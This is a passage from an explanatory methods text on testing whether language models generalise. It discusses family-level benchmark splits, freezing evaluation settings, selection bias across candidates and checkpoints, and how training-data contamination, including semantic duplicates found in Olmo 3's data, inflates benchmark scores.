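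Splitting by hash gives shares close to the target when there are thousands of families, but it may not when there are only 20. If a hash sends each family to the test with probability 0.6, the test gets 12 of the 20 on average but fewer than 10 about one time in eight. With few families, it is safer to shuffle the list with a recorded seed and cut it at fixed points. The developer can also balance the parts on a property that affects difficulty, such as the number of steps, by shuffling and cutting separately within each level of that property.

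The developer then checks for overlap between the training and test sets. *FinVector-Market-4B* reports that no group name appears in more than one part of its split. This check is necessary and easy, but it compares only group names, so it would miss two groups with different names and the same content. The developer should also replace the names and numbers in each item with placeholders, find the closest training item to each test item, and read the nearest pairs. Checking for overlap with the pre-training data requires other methods, since the developer of an adapted model often can't see that data.

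At a minimum, the seed that assigns families and the seeds that generate instances need to be fixed. If the instance seeds aren't fixed, a developer can draw a new set of puzzles after a disappointing result, and the new set may be easier by luck. Fixed seeds also ensure that every model is tested on the same puzzles.

### The split in *HarnessMinusMinus*

In *HarnessMinusMinus*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied these steps to a harness, in this case software that lets a language model operate web pages from screenshots. They wanted to reduce the number of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, by letting the harness carry out several planned clicks without calling the model each time. Training here meant revising the harness, including its prompts and its rules for reusing a plan, on training tasks. The parameters of the model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not change. The test families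 were new to the harness, but they come from MiniWoB++, a public benchmark, so the model's pre-training data may have included them.

MiniWoB++ is a collection of small web-page tasks. Jiang and colleagues took 20 families with eight instances each. Four families, or 32 tasks, went to training: logging in, ticking checkboxes, entering text and clicking a sequence of buttons. Four more went to validation, and the remaining twelve, or 96 tasks, went to the test. The team excluded numbered and pop-up variants of the same page beforehand, so that near-duplicates could not end up in different parts of the split. They also fixed the seeds before any run.

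The team used results on the training tasks to guide revisions, and used the validation tasks only to choose among finished versions. Before the test, they froze the chosen version, the model, the prompt, the limit of 15 actions and the scorer. A task counted as solved only if the benchmark's own reward was exactly 1, and running out of actions counted as failure.

A revised version of the harness, with a shortened prompt, solved all 32 training tasks, 6 of the 32 validation tasks and 60 of the 96 test tasks. A plain harness that called the model at every step did about as well on both held-out parts, solving 6 validation tasks and 58 test tasks. The revised harness's fall from 100% on training to 62.5% on the test therefore doesn't by itself show that it did worse because the families were unfamiliar. The validation families were evidently much harder than the others. On the test, the revised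 harness used 4,060 tokens per task against the plain harness's 8,140, so its 50% saving carried over to the twelve new families. The result supports the claim "halves the tokens on new families of small web tasks with about the same success", but not "solves more of them". Even the supported claim rests on twelve families rather than 96 independent tasks, because the eight instances of each family share most of their difficulties.

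The same team built a second split on forms, with the same numbers of families and instances. Each family is a form schema (one set of fields), and no schema appears in more than one part. The team balanced the test part by including four schemas with 8 fields, four with 10 and four with 12. The balance mattered because one version solved every form with 8 fields but only half of those with 12. A later version solved all 96 test forms. But all 20 schemas use the same two-column layout, with the text to enter printed beside each field, so the result supports a claim about new forms in this layout. To support a claim about new layouts, the team would have needed more than one layout and would have had to group the forms by layout.

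### One fixed test set or each family in turn

Jiang and colleagues held out one fixed set of families. The alternative is to leave out each family in turn, as Shlomi and colleagues did with EmbedPlan's nine planning domains. With K families, the developer trains K models and averages

(1/K) × Σ A₋f(f),

where A₋f(f) is the accuracy on family f of the model trained on all the other families.

Holding out each family in turn makes good use of scarce data, because every family is tested once and each model still trains on the other K − 1. A fixed split of 20 families may leave only four for training. Holding out each family also shows which ones a model handles poorly after training on the others, and the developer can report any family whose term in the sum is far below the rest.

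The average describes K different models, though, and the developer may release none of them. The developer would probably train the released model on all K families, leaving none to test it on. Leaving out each family in turn therefore supports a claim about a training method, such as "a model trained this way on 19 families tends to do this well on a twentieth". For a claim about a particular model, the developer can use a fixed test set. Leaving out each family in turn is also expensive, because it takes 20 rounds of reinforcement learning.

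After a full round of rotation, the developer has seen a result for every task family and may change the training method because of it. A second round would then no longer test the method on families that played no part in its design. The developer can combine rotation with a fixed test set by first setting aside a group of test families and rotating only among the rest. The developer can then use the rotation to help choose the training method and the fixed group to test the outcome.

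### Splits that require support in training

Some claims need test tasks that share something with the training tasks, the reverse of a family-level split. EvoAgentBench, for example, tests whether agents learn from experience. The agent, or a method attached to it, works through training tasks and stores lessons, such as written procedures or past cases, to use on later tasks. If a test task had nothing in common with the training tasks, the stored lessons could not help, and a failure would be weak evidence of how well the agent had learned.

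Gao and colleagues therefore require every test task to share at least one procedure with a training task, though no task appears on both sides. They connected tasks that shared a procedure, divided the resulting network into clusters, and drew test tasks only where a training task in the same cluster offered support. The result was 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks in web research, programming contests, software repair and office work. The main measure is the gain,

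Δ = average of [score with the lessons − score without them],

over the test tasks.

The benchmark's prepared procedures raised scores in all four areas, but no automatic method raised them in every setting. Relevant lessons were guaranteed to be available, so the problem seems to lie in how the automatic methods extract, find or apply them.

A positive gain supports the claim "reuses a procedure from earlier tasks on new tasks that call for it", but not "handles kinds of task it has never met", because the design removes those tasks. Of the 2,605 tasks in the source benchmarks, only 1,108 had procedures specific enough and widely shared enough to remain in the network. Absolute scores on the test set also need caution, since the selection tried to avoid filling it with tasks that every model had already solved or failed.

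### What "unseen" means in ALFWorld

ALFWorld, a text simulator of household tasks, shows how one word can refer to several boundaries. An agent reads a description of a room and types commands such as "take mug 1". The six task types are placing an object, examining one under a lamp, placing two objects, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before placing it.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark with two official test sets. The "seen" set uses rooms from the training data with the objects arranged differently, and the "unseen" set uses rooms that were not in the training data. All six types of task appear in training, so an agent can score 100% on the unseen set without facing a new type.

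Papers that use the benchmark vary in how much of this they explain. In *EnactOpt*, Feng, Pan and colleagues (2026) revised a harness on 30 training tasks and tested it on 140 seen and 134 unseen ones. They explain that the unseen set changes the scene but "retains the same task families", and that their results concern transfer within a benchmark "rather than transfer of one harness across benchmarks", so readers know what the claim covers. In *EnvHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also use ALFWorld, and call their training and evaluation episodes "strictly disjoint". On its own, that phrase rules out only repeated episodes, so readers can't tell from it whether the rooms or the types of task are new.

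*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses its own split by task type. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was post-trained on four types, and two were held out: cooling an object and placing two objects. The paper compares a prompted model without this training, ordinary reinforcement learning, and its own method, which trains the agent over several attempts at the same task so that it learns from failed ones.

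| Task type | Prompting only | Reinforcement learning | Training over several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one object (trained) | 91.9% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Examine under a lamp (trained) | 52.9% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Clean and place (trained) | 48.4% | 67.9% | 90.2% |
| Heat and place (trained) | 44.8% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
| Cool and place (held out) | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Place two objects (held out) | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

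With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's success rate ranged from 68% to 96% across the trained task types and was 58% and 36% on the two held-out types. Part of that gap is due to difficulty, since the prompted model also did worst on the held-out types. Some of what the agent learned did carry over, because reinforcement learning improved on prompting by about 15 points on each held-out type, but this was less than the gains of 42 points on heating and 30 on examining.

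Even with this split, the held-out tasks have a lot in common with the training tasks. To cool an object, the agent finds it, carries it to an appliance and then puts it somewhere, which is almost the same procedure as heating one. Placing two objects repeats the procedure for placing one. A stricter split would treat cleaning, heating and cooling as one family and hold out all three. The results in the table support the claim that the skill "carries over to close relatives of the trained tasks", but they don't show how the agent would do on a household task with a different structure.

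The choice of boundary matters because some improvements consist of advice about particular types of task. In a separate ALFWorld experiment, *HarnessMinusMinus* compared sets of instructions for the same model on 2,133 tasks. The model succeeded on 62.0% of tasks with only a paragraph about the task families, 49.2% with general guidance, and 65.7% with both. Advice on how to heat an egg helps in any kitchen, so its full benefit would show up in a test with new rooms but not in one with new types of task.

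### What freezing prevents

A developer rarely tests just one version of a model. Suppose there are 20 candidates, all with a true accuracy of 50%, and each answers 100 independent questions. The standard deviation of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate will score about 59%. It looks 9 points better than it is, although nobody cheated and all the candidates are equally good. On new questions it would return to about 50%.

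The expected excess depends on the number of candidates and questions. With two candidates it is about 3 points, and with 100 it is about 12.5. With 20 candidates and 1,000 questions it is about 3. If all the candidates answer the same questions, they tend to fail on the same hard ones, which shifts their scores together and favours none of them. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce 9.3 points to 6.6.

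Choosing the best candidate is sensible, as long as the developer uses validation data and does not report the score used to choose it as an estimate of its accuracy.

Selection can also enter through the test itself. If the model fails on Kakuro, the developer may decide that Kakuro is really arithmetic and drop it from the logic puzzles. The argument might be a good one, but the developer would not have looked for it if the model had succeeded. The same can happen with any part of the evaluation that the developer can still change after seeing the results.

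| Fix before the test | What the developer could otherwise do after seeing results |
|---|---|
| The families in each part, and the rule for merging them | Drop or move a family on which the model fails |
| The instances and their seeds | Draw new instances until the score improves |
| The prompt, the tools and the limits on time, tokens and actions | Give the favoured model more room |
| The number of attempts and how they count | Report the best of several runs |
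| The scorer, including its treatment of crashes and missing answers | Accept near-misses or leave out failed runs |
| The rule for choosing a checkpoint | Report the checkpoint that did best on the test |
| The baselines and the effort spent on tuning them | Compare a tuned model with an untuned rival |
| The main measure and the result that would count as success | Emphasise whichever measure looks best |

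Small entries in this table can affect a comparison. On the 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks, Feng and colleagues' method beat a rival, GEPA, by 3.73 points, or five tasks. They counted one GEPA run that had no score as a failure. If that run had succeeded, the lead would have been four tasks. The rule is defensible, and they state it, but a rule about missing runs is more convincing if it is set before any runs go missing.

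A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved during training. Reinforcement learning can produce dozens of them, and accuracy on new families may rise and then fall as the model specialises in its training puzzles. Picking a checkpoint therefore means choosing among many candidates, which introduces the same bias as in the example of the 20. One usable rule is to take the checkpoint with the highest average accuracy over the validation families, or the earliest of these if there is a tie.

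### Why validation needs its own families

It might seem enough to validate on some zebra puzzles and test on others. This removes the luck of individual questions, but luck is only part of what selection picks up. Write candidate j's expected accuracy on family f as

m(j) + d(j, f),

where m(j) is its average over all the families in the claim and d(j, f) is how much better or worse it does on family f in particular. A candidate that wins on zebra puzzles probably has a high m, a high d for zebra puzzles and some luck. New zebra puzzles take away the luck and leave d in place. The test would again overstate m, which is what a claim about new kinds of puzzle concerns. If the test uses other families, the candidate's talent for zebra puzzles no longer counts.

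The validation families should differ from the training families too, because candidates that perform alike on familiar tasks can differ on new ones. Feng and colleagues revised and selected harnesses using only the standard conditions of VLABench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, then also tested them under changed instructions and surroundings. Revising the harness's two components together gave 63.8% success under standard conditions and 55.7% under changed ones, while revising them separately gave 63.3% and 50.9%. In another variant, the optimiser was told only whether each task had succeeded. Its revision would have passed validation under standard conditions, where success rose by 3.8 points over the starting harness, but success fell by 1.9 points under changed conditions.

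Image researchers met this problem earlier. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared test bed for methods meant to help an image classifier handle new kinds of picture, such as sketches after training on photographs. They pointed out that many researchers did not report how they had chosen their settings, and argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing them. When they tuned all the methods in the same way, none beat ordinary training by more than about a point on average.

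DomainBed also gives a reason for caution about separate validation families. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by leaving out one kind of picture at a time, the resulting models did somewhat worse than those chosen by validating on familiar kinds. Their datasets had only a handful of kinds, so leaving one out removed a large share of the training data and meant judging the settings on very few new kinds. The four validation families in *HarnessMinusMinus*, on which both harnesses solved 6 of 32 tasks, were similarly uninformative about the test. Validating on new families is right in principle for a claim about new families, but it works only if there are enough of them.

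### Evidence that a split was frozen

Readers usually have only the developer's word that the test came last, but a hash can provide some evidence. The developer runs the test files through a function such as SHA-256 and publishes the resulting 64-character string. Changing one digit in one puzzle would produce a different string, so anyone who later receives the files can repeat the calculation to check that they haven't changed. *LeakScale* records such a hash for its generated tasks, together with the seed, and reports that rerunning the generator produced identical files.

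The hash lets readers detect changes to the split, but it doesn't prove when the split was fixed. To prove that, the developer has to deposit the hash before the test, somewhere that records a date the developer can't alter. Even then, the developer could deposit hashes for five different splits and report only the one with the best result. Preregistration reduces this risk because the developer deposits a dated plan that names the claim, the split, the main measure and the analysis, which readers can compare with the paper.

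A plan of this kind is most useful when it sets a threshold that the result could fail to meet. Before comparing two ways of reusing plans on the form-filling tasks, *HarnessMinusMinus* required at least 24 successes on the 32 training tasks, lower token use and no loss of success. The harness then solved 27. Ma and colleagues tested their method on 16 small networks whose internal structure they had built themselves. Twelve of these had no shared internal state, but the method wrongly reported one in one of them. The error rate was therefore 8.3% against a tolerance of 5%, and they write that they cannot claim to have met the tolerance in full. With only twelve networks, a single error was bound to exceed the tolerance, which they could have seen when planning the test.

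Having people outside the team write part of the test gives stronger protection. *NoeVera* (2026) tests AI systems on drawing conclusions from evidence. Its developers tuned every system, including the baselines, on 24 tasks and held back 48. They sealed 33 of these before freezing any system. Three outside researchers wrote the other 15 after all the systems were frozen, so nobody could have adapted a system to them. The team then ran all 48 in one campaign. The drawback is that the outside set is small, so each of its tasks is worth almost 7 percentage points of the score on that set.

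Even a frozen test set becomes a less reliable test of generalisation if the developer keeps using it. *P(Yes)* (2026), a study of models that make multiple-choice and yes-or-no decisions, draws its form-filling tests from a pool of 5,657 tasks that its developers froze before evaluating any model on it. A flag on each task shows whether an earlier experiment had selected it or another task from the same scenario. The developers then used one of the resulting sets repeatedly to confirm their findings, and they describe it as "not a pristine holdout". Readers can discount the score a little for this reason or, better, use the flags to look at the unexposed tasks separately.

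*HarnessMinusMinus* raises a similar question because it scores several versions of its harness on the same 96 MiniWoB++ test tasks. Its rules forbid using test outcomes to revise the harness. This prevents direct tuning, but researchers who know an earlier version's test results may still be influenced by them when deciding what to try next. A log of every run on the test set, with the number of versions tried, would help readers judge how much selection has taken place.

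### When a frozen set ages

One objection to freezing a test is that it gets worse with time. Its questions appear in papers and online, and may end up in the next model's pre-training data. Developers learn what scores well on it. Models may also become too good for it. In *HarnessMinusMinus*, two harnesses each solved all 96 form-filling tasks, so those tasks can no longer show which harness is better.

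The usual reply is to freeze each set for a limited time and then replace it with a new, dated one. LiveCodeBench, one of the sources for EvoAgentBench, collects programming-contest problems with their release dates, so a tester can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. Each set stays fixed while people compare models on it, and they can state which set a claim is based on.

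A replacement set may be harder or easier than the old one. Models scored lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test, for example. A tester should also run some older models on the new set. If an unchanged model drops by 8 points, a similar drop in its successor's score is no sign of decline. However, the older model's training data may have included some of the old questions, and part of its drop would then come from losing that advantage.

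If the claim is about new families, the replacement test also has to contain new families. Once the developer knows that the test consists of zebra puzzles and Kakuro, the next round of post-training can include both. Newly generated puzzles of those two kinds would still show whether the model had memorised the old ones, but not whether it can solve kinds it hasn't practised.

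## Checking whether the held-out tasks were in the training data

A family-level split covers only the data the developer divides. If the Sudoku model does well on held-out zebra puzzles, it may have learned elimination from Sudoku, or it may have learned to solve zebra puzzles in pre-training. Developers who start from another company's model often can't check the pre-training data to find out which, and outsiders who test a closed model can't see the post-training data either.

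### Duplicates and practice

An exact duplicate is a training item that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate has the same solution as the test item but different wording. For a zebra puzzle, that could be the same puzzle with shapes in place of colours and the clues reordered. Even if the training data contains no duplicates, it may contain other zebra puzzles, which give the model practice at the kind of task in the test.

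The claim determines which overlap matters. If the developer claims that the model solves new zebra puzzles, only duplicates of the test items in the training data would undermine the result. If the developer claims that the model solves kinds of puzzle it has never practised, any substantial number of zebra puzzles in the training data would undermine the result, however different they are from the ones in the test.

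Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed how much practice alone can matter. By "training on the test task" they mean using knowledge of the test tasks during training, for example by adding questions and answers to the pre-training data. They regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it distorts comparisons between models. They tested 56 base models, meaning models without any announced post-training, and fitted the equation

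A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pre-training, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computing power. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and 19 points on the word problems of GSM8K.

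Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to about half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Models with more pre-training still scored higher, so the fine-tuning had not erased all differences between the models.

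Practice at multiple choice is a better explanation for the original gap than leaked test answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared newer and older models on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, using two formats. The newer models had no clear advantage when the score depended on the probability the model gave each answer as a continuation of the question. They had a large advantage when the prompt listed the options and the model had to pick one, as in MMLU. Memorised answers should help in both formats. The models in this study are now old, but the same problem affects any comparison of two models on a supposedly new task when we don't know how much practice each has had at it.

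### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

Researchers need a model with public training data to look for semantic duplicates. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They searched all of its post-training data and a random 1% of its pre-training data for items matching four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (competitive programming problems), ZebraLogic (zebra puzzles) and part of MuSR (murder mysteries with two suspects).

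The researchers first used a model to turn each text into a vector, called an embedding. Texts with similar content tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, the researchers took 100 close matches from each of five training datasets. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each match was a semantic duplicate, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro re-examined the pairs that Flash had flagged. The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems.

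Developers usually filter their training data by looking for text it shares with a benchmark, such as the same 13 words in a row. These filters miss pairs like one from MBPP, in which the test asks for a Python function to find the volume of a sphere and the training text contains the same formula in another programming language. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published filters and ran them on the duplicate pairs they had found.

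| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13-word match, as for GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.8% | Under 0.1% |
| All the methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

No single method removed more than 6.5%. These figures cover only the duplicates left after the Olmo team's own filtering, which may already have caught the easiest ones, so these methods might do better on raw data.

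Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the accuracy of the judge, on which the prevalence figures depend. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. Where the test problem was a special case of the training problem, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. They describe their prevalence figures as lower bounds because the judge missed more pairs than it wrongly flagged and the search covered only the closest matches.

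That conclusion is safer for MBPP than for CodeForces. A problem counts as contaminated if even one of its matches is a duplicate, so false alarms accumulate. If the judge wrongly flagged each non-duplicate with probability f, independently, then a problem with n matches and no real duplicate would still have a flagged match with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For f = 1% and n = 100, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. False alarms hardly matter on MBPP, because about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain. They matter more on CodeForces, where problems had only a few duplicates each. The judge raised no false alarms on the 46 CodeForces pairs that the researchers had labelled as unrelated or merely related, but 46 pairs are too few to rule out a rate of 1%. The second judge would have removed some errors. False alarms have less effect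 on the finding that 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their single closest match.

The definition of a duplicate matters at least as much. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Of the pairs they confirmed, 63.2% for CodeForces and 42.9% for MBPP were different problems solved by the same algorithm. One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training item counted as its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The same algorithm solves both, but the solver of the test problem must first think of replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1, which is a good part of solving it.

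Whether such a pair is contamination depends on the claim. The pair would undermine a claim that the model can devise algorithms it hasn't met, but a claim that it can recognise where a known algorithm applies assumes it has had training of this kind. So the 76% is not the share of CodeForces problems whose answers were in the training data.

### How much duplicates raise scores

To measure the effect of duplicates in training data, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks, MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP, in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, then tested it on the original items in both halves. For MuSR and ZebraLogic, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning in the training solutions. They also tested the model on a related control benchmark, where scores should rise if the training taught a broad skill but not if it taught only the target benchmark.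 The controls were True Detective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Training items | Before | Trained half | Untrained half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, same logic with several story facts changed | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
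| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP, new Python solutions | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the untrained half of MuSR by 22 points, while the control's accuracy barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain extends to other items in the benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

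The untrained half gained as much as the trained half, although the model had trained on no duplicates of its items. Duplicates of particular mysteries therefore can't explain the gain. It more likely came from practice, since one generator produced all the mysteries and the untrained ones were new instances of a trained family. The worked solutions also contributed. In a shorter training run on exact duplicates, solutions from Claude Opus 4.5 raised the score to 87.1%, while solutions from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini raised it to 82.5%. Duplicates on the web rarely include such careful reasoning, so they might have less effect.

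The controls are weak evidence that the gains were shallow. The model scored 28% on True Detective, where random guessing gives about 24%, and a test that hard might not show a real improvement in solving mysteries. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so a model could become much better at logic puzzles without scoring higher on it. HumanEval is a closer match to MBPP, since both test writing short Python functions. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, the model's HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points, more than its score on MBPP's untrained half did. The standard error on each HumanEval score is almost 4 points, so the size of that rise is uncertain, but the rise doesn't fit shallow generalisation.

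The researchers also tested whether training on similar texts would help as much as training on duplicates. They fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate training texts closest to the test items. The MBPP score rose by only 2.4 points, within the margin of error. The MuSR score hardly changed either, but Olmo's post-training data contained nothing like MuSR's mysteries, so even the closest texts had little in common with them.

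The experiments so far used far more duplicates than a model would normally be trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a realistic rate from the sampled MBPP matches, which came from the closest 0.1% of training texts and 40% of which were duplicates. That gives 0.001 × 0.4, or about 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples. They then trained three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples. They also trained fresh copies of the same models on those examples with 500 replaced by semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 mysteries was as follows.

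| Starting model | Before | Ordinary data | With semantic duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

This is the study's strongest experiment, because both versions of each model had the same starting point and differed only in the duplicates. However, the duplication rate is realistic only for each individual item. One training example in twenty was a murder mystery, and the model saw each of them ten times. The rate also comes from MBPP, while the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. On Olmo, duplicates made no difference to the untrained half after five passes, and the later gap arose partly because the version with ordinary data got worse. The differences of 10 to 11 points show that a realistic number of duplicates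 per item can matter, but they are not a correction to subtract from published scores.

### Open training data

When the training data are public, testers can search them directly for overlap with the test, and can sometimes trace the overlap to a stage of training. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test puzzles in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. The model's score rose from 18% to 28.4% in an earlier stage of post-training, in which the researchers found no duplicates, and then to 32.9% with reinforcement learning. The duplicates probably explain some of the final 4.5-point rise, but not the larger rise before it.

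It is easier to confirm that an item was in the pre-training data than to rule it out. If a puzzle occurs k times, a random 1% sample contains at least one copy with probability 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is less than 10% for ten copies. It is easier to find out whether a whole family was common. If the data contain 10,000 zebra puzzles, a 1% sample should contain about 100. A developer making a claim about new families can therefore learn a good deal from a small sample, but one who needs to rule out duplicates of particular items has to search all the data.

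Some developers now search their own post-training data for more than shared strings. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. This is a much better check than a 13-word filter, but it covers only those 1,535 tasks and doesn't show what a model learned before it trained on them.

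### Controlling pre-training itself

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about what was in the pre-training data by pre-training the model themselves. This is too expensive for the largest language models but feasible for some protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as language models learn from text. Proteins with a common evolutionary ancestor, called homologues, often have similar sequences and functions. If the pre-training data includes a homologue of a test protein, the model may do well on the test protein just because the two are similar.

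*Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, divides proteins into training, validation and test sets with no detectable homology between them. It uses the same division for pre-training and for the later task of finding and labelling the functional units within a protein. The researchers kept the model's design, computing power and later training the same, and varied only how much the pre-training data overlapped with the test set.

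Overlap substantially increased the share of these units that the model found in the test proteins. Training loss and validation results barely changed, so the usual measures of progress did not reveal the problem. Because only the overlap differed, the design supports a causal claim that overlap raised the test score without improving generalisation more broadly. Some distant relatives may still have gone undetected because their sequences are too different for current methods to match.

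Szymborski and Emad also trained small protein models on data that controlled for leakage, and confirmed that existing pre-trained models leak information into tests of whether two proteins interact (*A flaw in using pre-trained pLLMs in protein-protein interaction inference models*). But the effect was small in practice in *UDSMProt*, an earlier study of protein classification. Features computed only from the training part of a database always did slightly worse than features computed from the whole database, test proteins included.

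Results like these can't be used to correct another model's score, because the size of the effect depends on the task and the amount of overlap. But they are a reason to be cautious about models whose pre-training nobody has controlled. A review of peptide research, *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development*, recommends conservative claims about generalisation when researchers can't rule out earlier exposure.

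### Inferring the absence of overlap from behaviour

Researchers cannot search a closed model's training data or repeat its pre-training. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to show by other means that their test was out-of-distribution for such models. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items asking whether an image contains a given object, such as a car. It focuses on objects that are peripheral to the scene or look unusual. To find them, the researchers used CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well text fits an image, and picked objects whose labels got a low score or ranked below another label.

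Lin and colleagues checked open models for overlap directly. They built a second dataset by the same rules as the benchmark and estimated what share of its image-text pairs had a match in each model's training data. A model passed if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that share was at most 5%. Of 50 models, 49 passed, and the researchers inferred that at least about 89% of comparable models would pass. They also compared the two datasets statistically and found them similar enough to apply the result to the benchmark.

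This calculation treats the 50 models as independent draws from a population that includes the models of interest. Open models often share training datasets, so 50 models may amount to far fewer independent cases. Closed models may also train on private collections that no open model uses. Even for the open models, passing allows up to 5% overlap, and an image could have appeared in training with a caption about something else.

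For closed models, Lin and colleagues relied on accuracy. All the closed models they tested did worse on the selected items than on ordinary ones, and the drops were within the range for open models. GPT-4o, for example, was 26% less accurate on the harder part of the benchmark. The researchers took these drops as evidence that the items were out-of-distribution for the closed models too.

The inference doesn't hold, because the items would probably be hard even for a model that had trained on similar ones. A fall in accuracy is evidence of unfamiliarity only if

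P(fall | items unfamiliar) > P(fall | items familiar),

and the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two. Lin and colleagues chose the items because two models had trouble matching them to their labels, and a small, half-hidden car is difficult to see whether or not such cars were common in training. Both probabilities are therefore likely to be high, and the ratio close to 1. The no-change rule in the EmbedPlan study showed the same problem, since its score fell on the unseen planning problems although it had learned nothing from the others.

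Lin and colleagues could check the inference by fine-tuning an open model on some images selected in the same way and testing it on the others. If its accuracy no longer fell, a fall in a closed model would be better evidence that the closed model hadn't been trained on such images. The benchmark supports the claim that current models often miss peripheral and unusual-looking objects, whatever was in their training data. That is useful to know for a system that has to notice pedestrians.

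### Claiming only the change from a known training step

A developer who can't establish what a model learned earlier can still measure what one further step of training changed. With A₀ and A₁ again standing for accuracy before and after training, T for the target test and K for the control benchmark, the gain on the target minus the gain on the control is

D = [A₁(T) − A₀(T)] − [A₁(K) − A₀(K)].

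Suppose the developer takes a closed model and trains it on known puzzle data that contain no zebra puzzles. The target is a set of 500 zebra puzzles, and the control is a set of 500 logic problems in ordinary prose. These are invented results:

| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (target) | 50% | 68% | 18 points |
| Prose logic problems (control) | 45% | 51% | 6 points |

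D is 12 points. The 6-point gain on the control suggests that the model improved somewhat at logic in general, and the other 12 points are specific to zebra puzzles or to something they share with the training puzzles, such as the format. If pre-training on zebra puzzles had added 15 points to both target scores, the model would have scored 35% and 53% without it, so the gain would still be 18 points and D still 12.

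The calculation assumes that earlier exposure raises accuracy by the same amount before and after the step. This assumption fails if the model has memorised some answers, because those items can't improve and the measured gain will be too small. It can also fail if the step helps the model use what it learned in pre-training. In the Countdown experiments, for example, post-training mainly taught the models when to use patterns they could already produce. If the same is true of this step, the developer could say that it raised accuracy on zebra puzzles by 18 points, but not that it taught the model to solve them from scratch.

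D also assumes that a broad improvement would raise both tests by the same number of points. This is rarely exactly true, but it is more plausible if the two tests are similarly difficult and the model starts well above chance on both. A broad suite can also serve as a control, but most of its tests may have little to do with the skill. In the MuSR experiment with several story facts changed, D is 21.9 − 1.5, or 20.4 points, but the control was too close to chance for this to mean much. For semantic duplicates of MBPP, D is 7.2 − 11.7, or −4.5 points, because the control gained more than the target.

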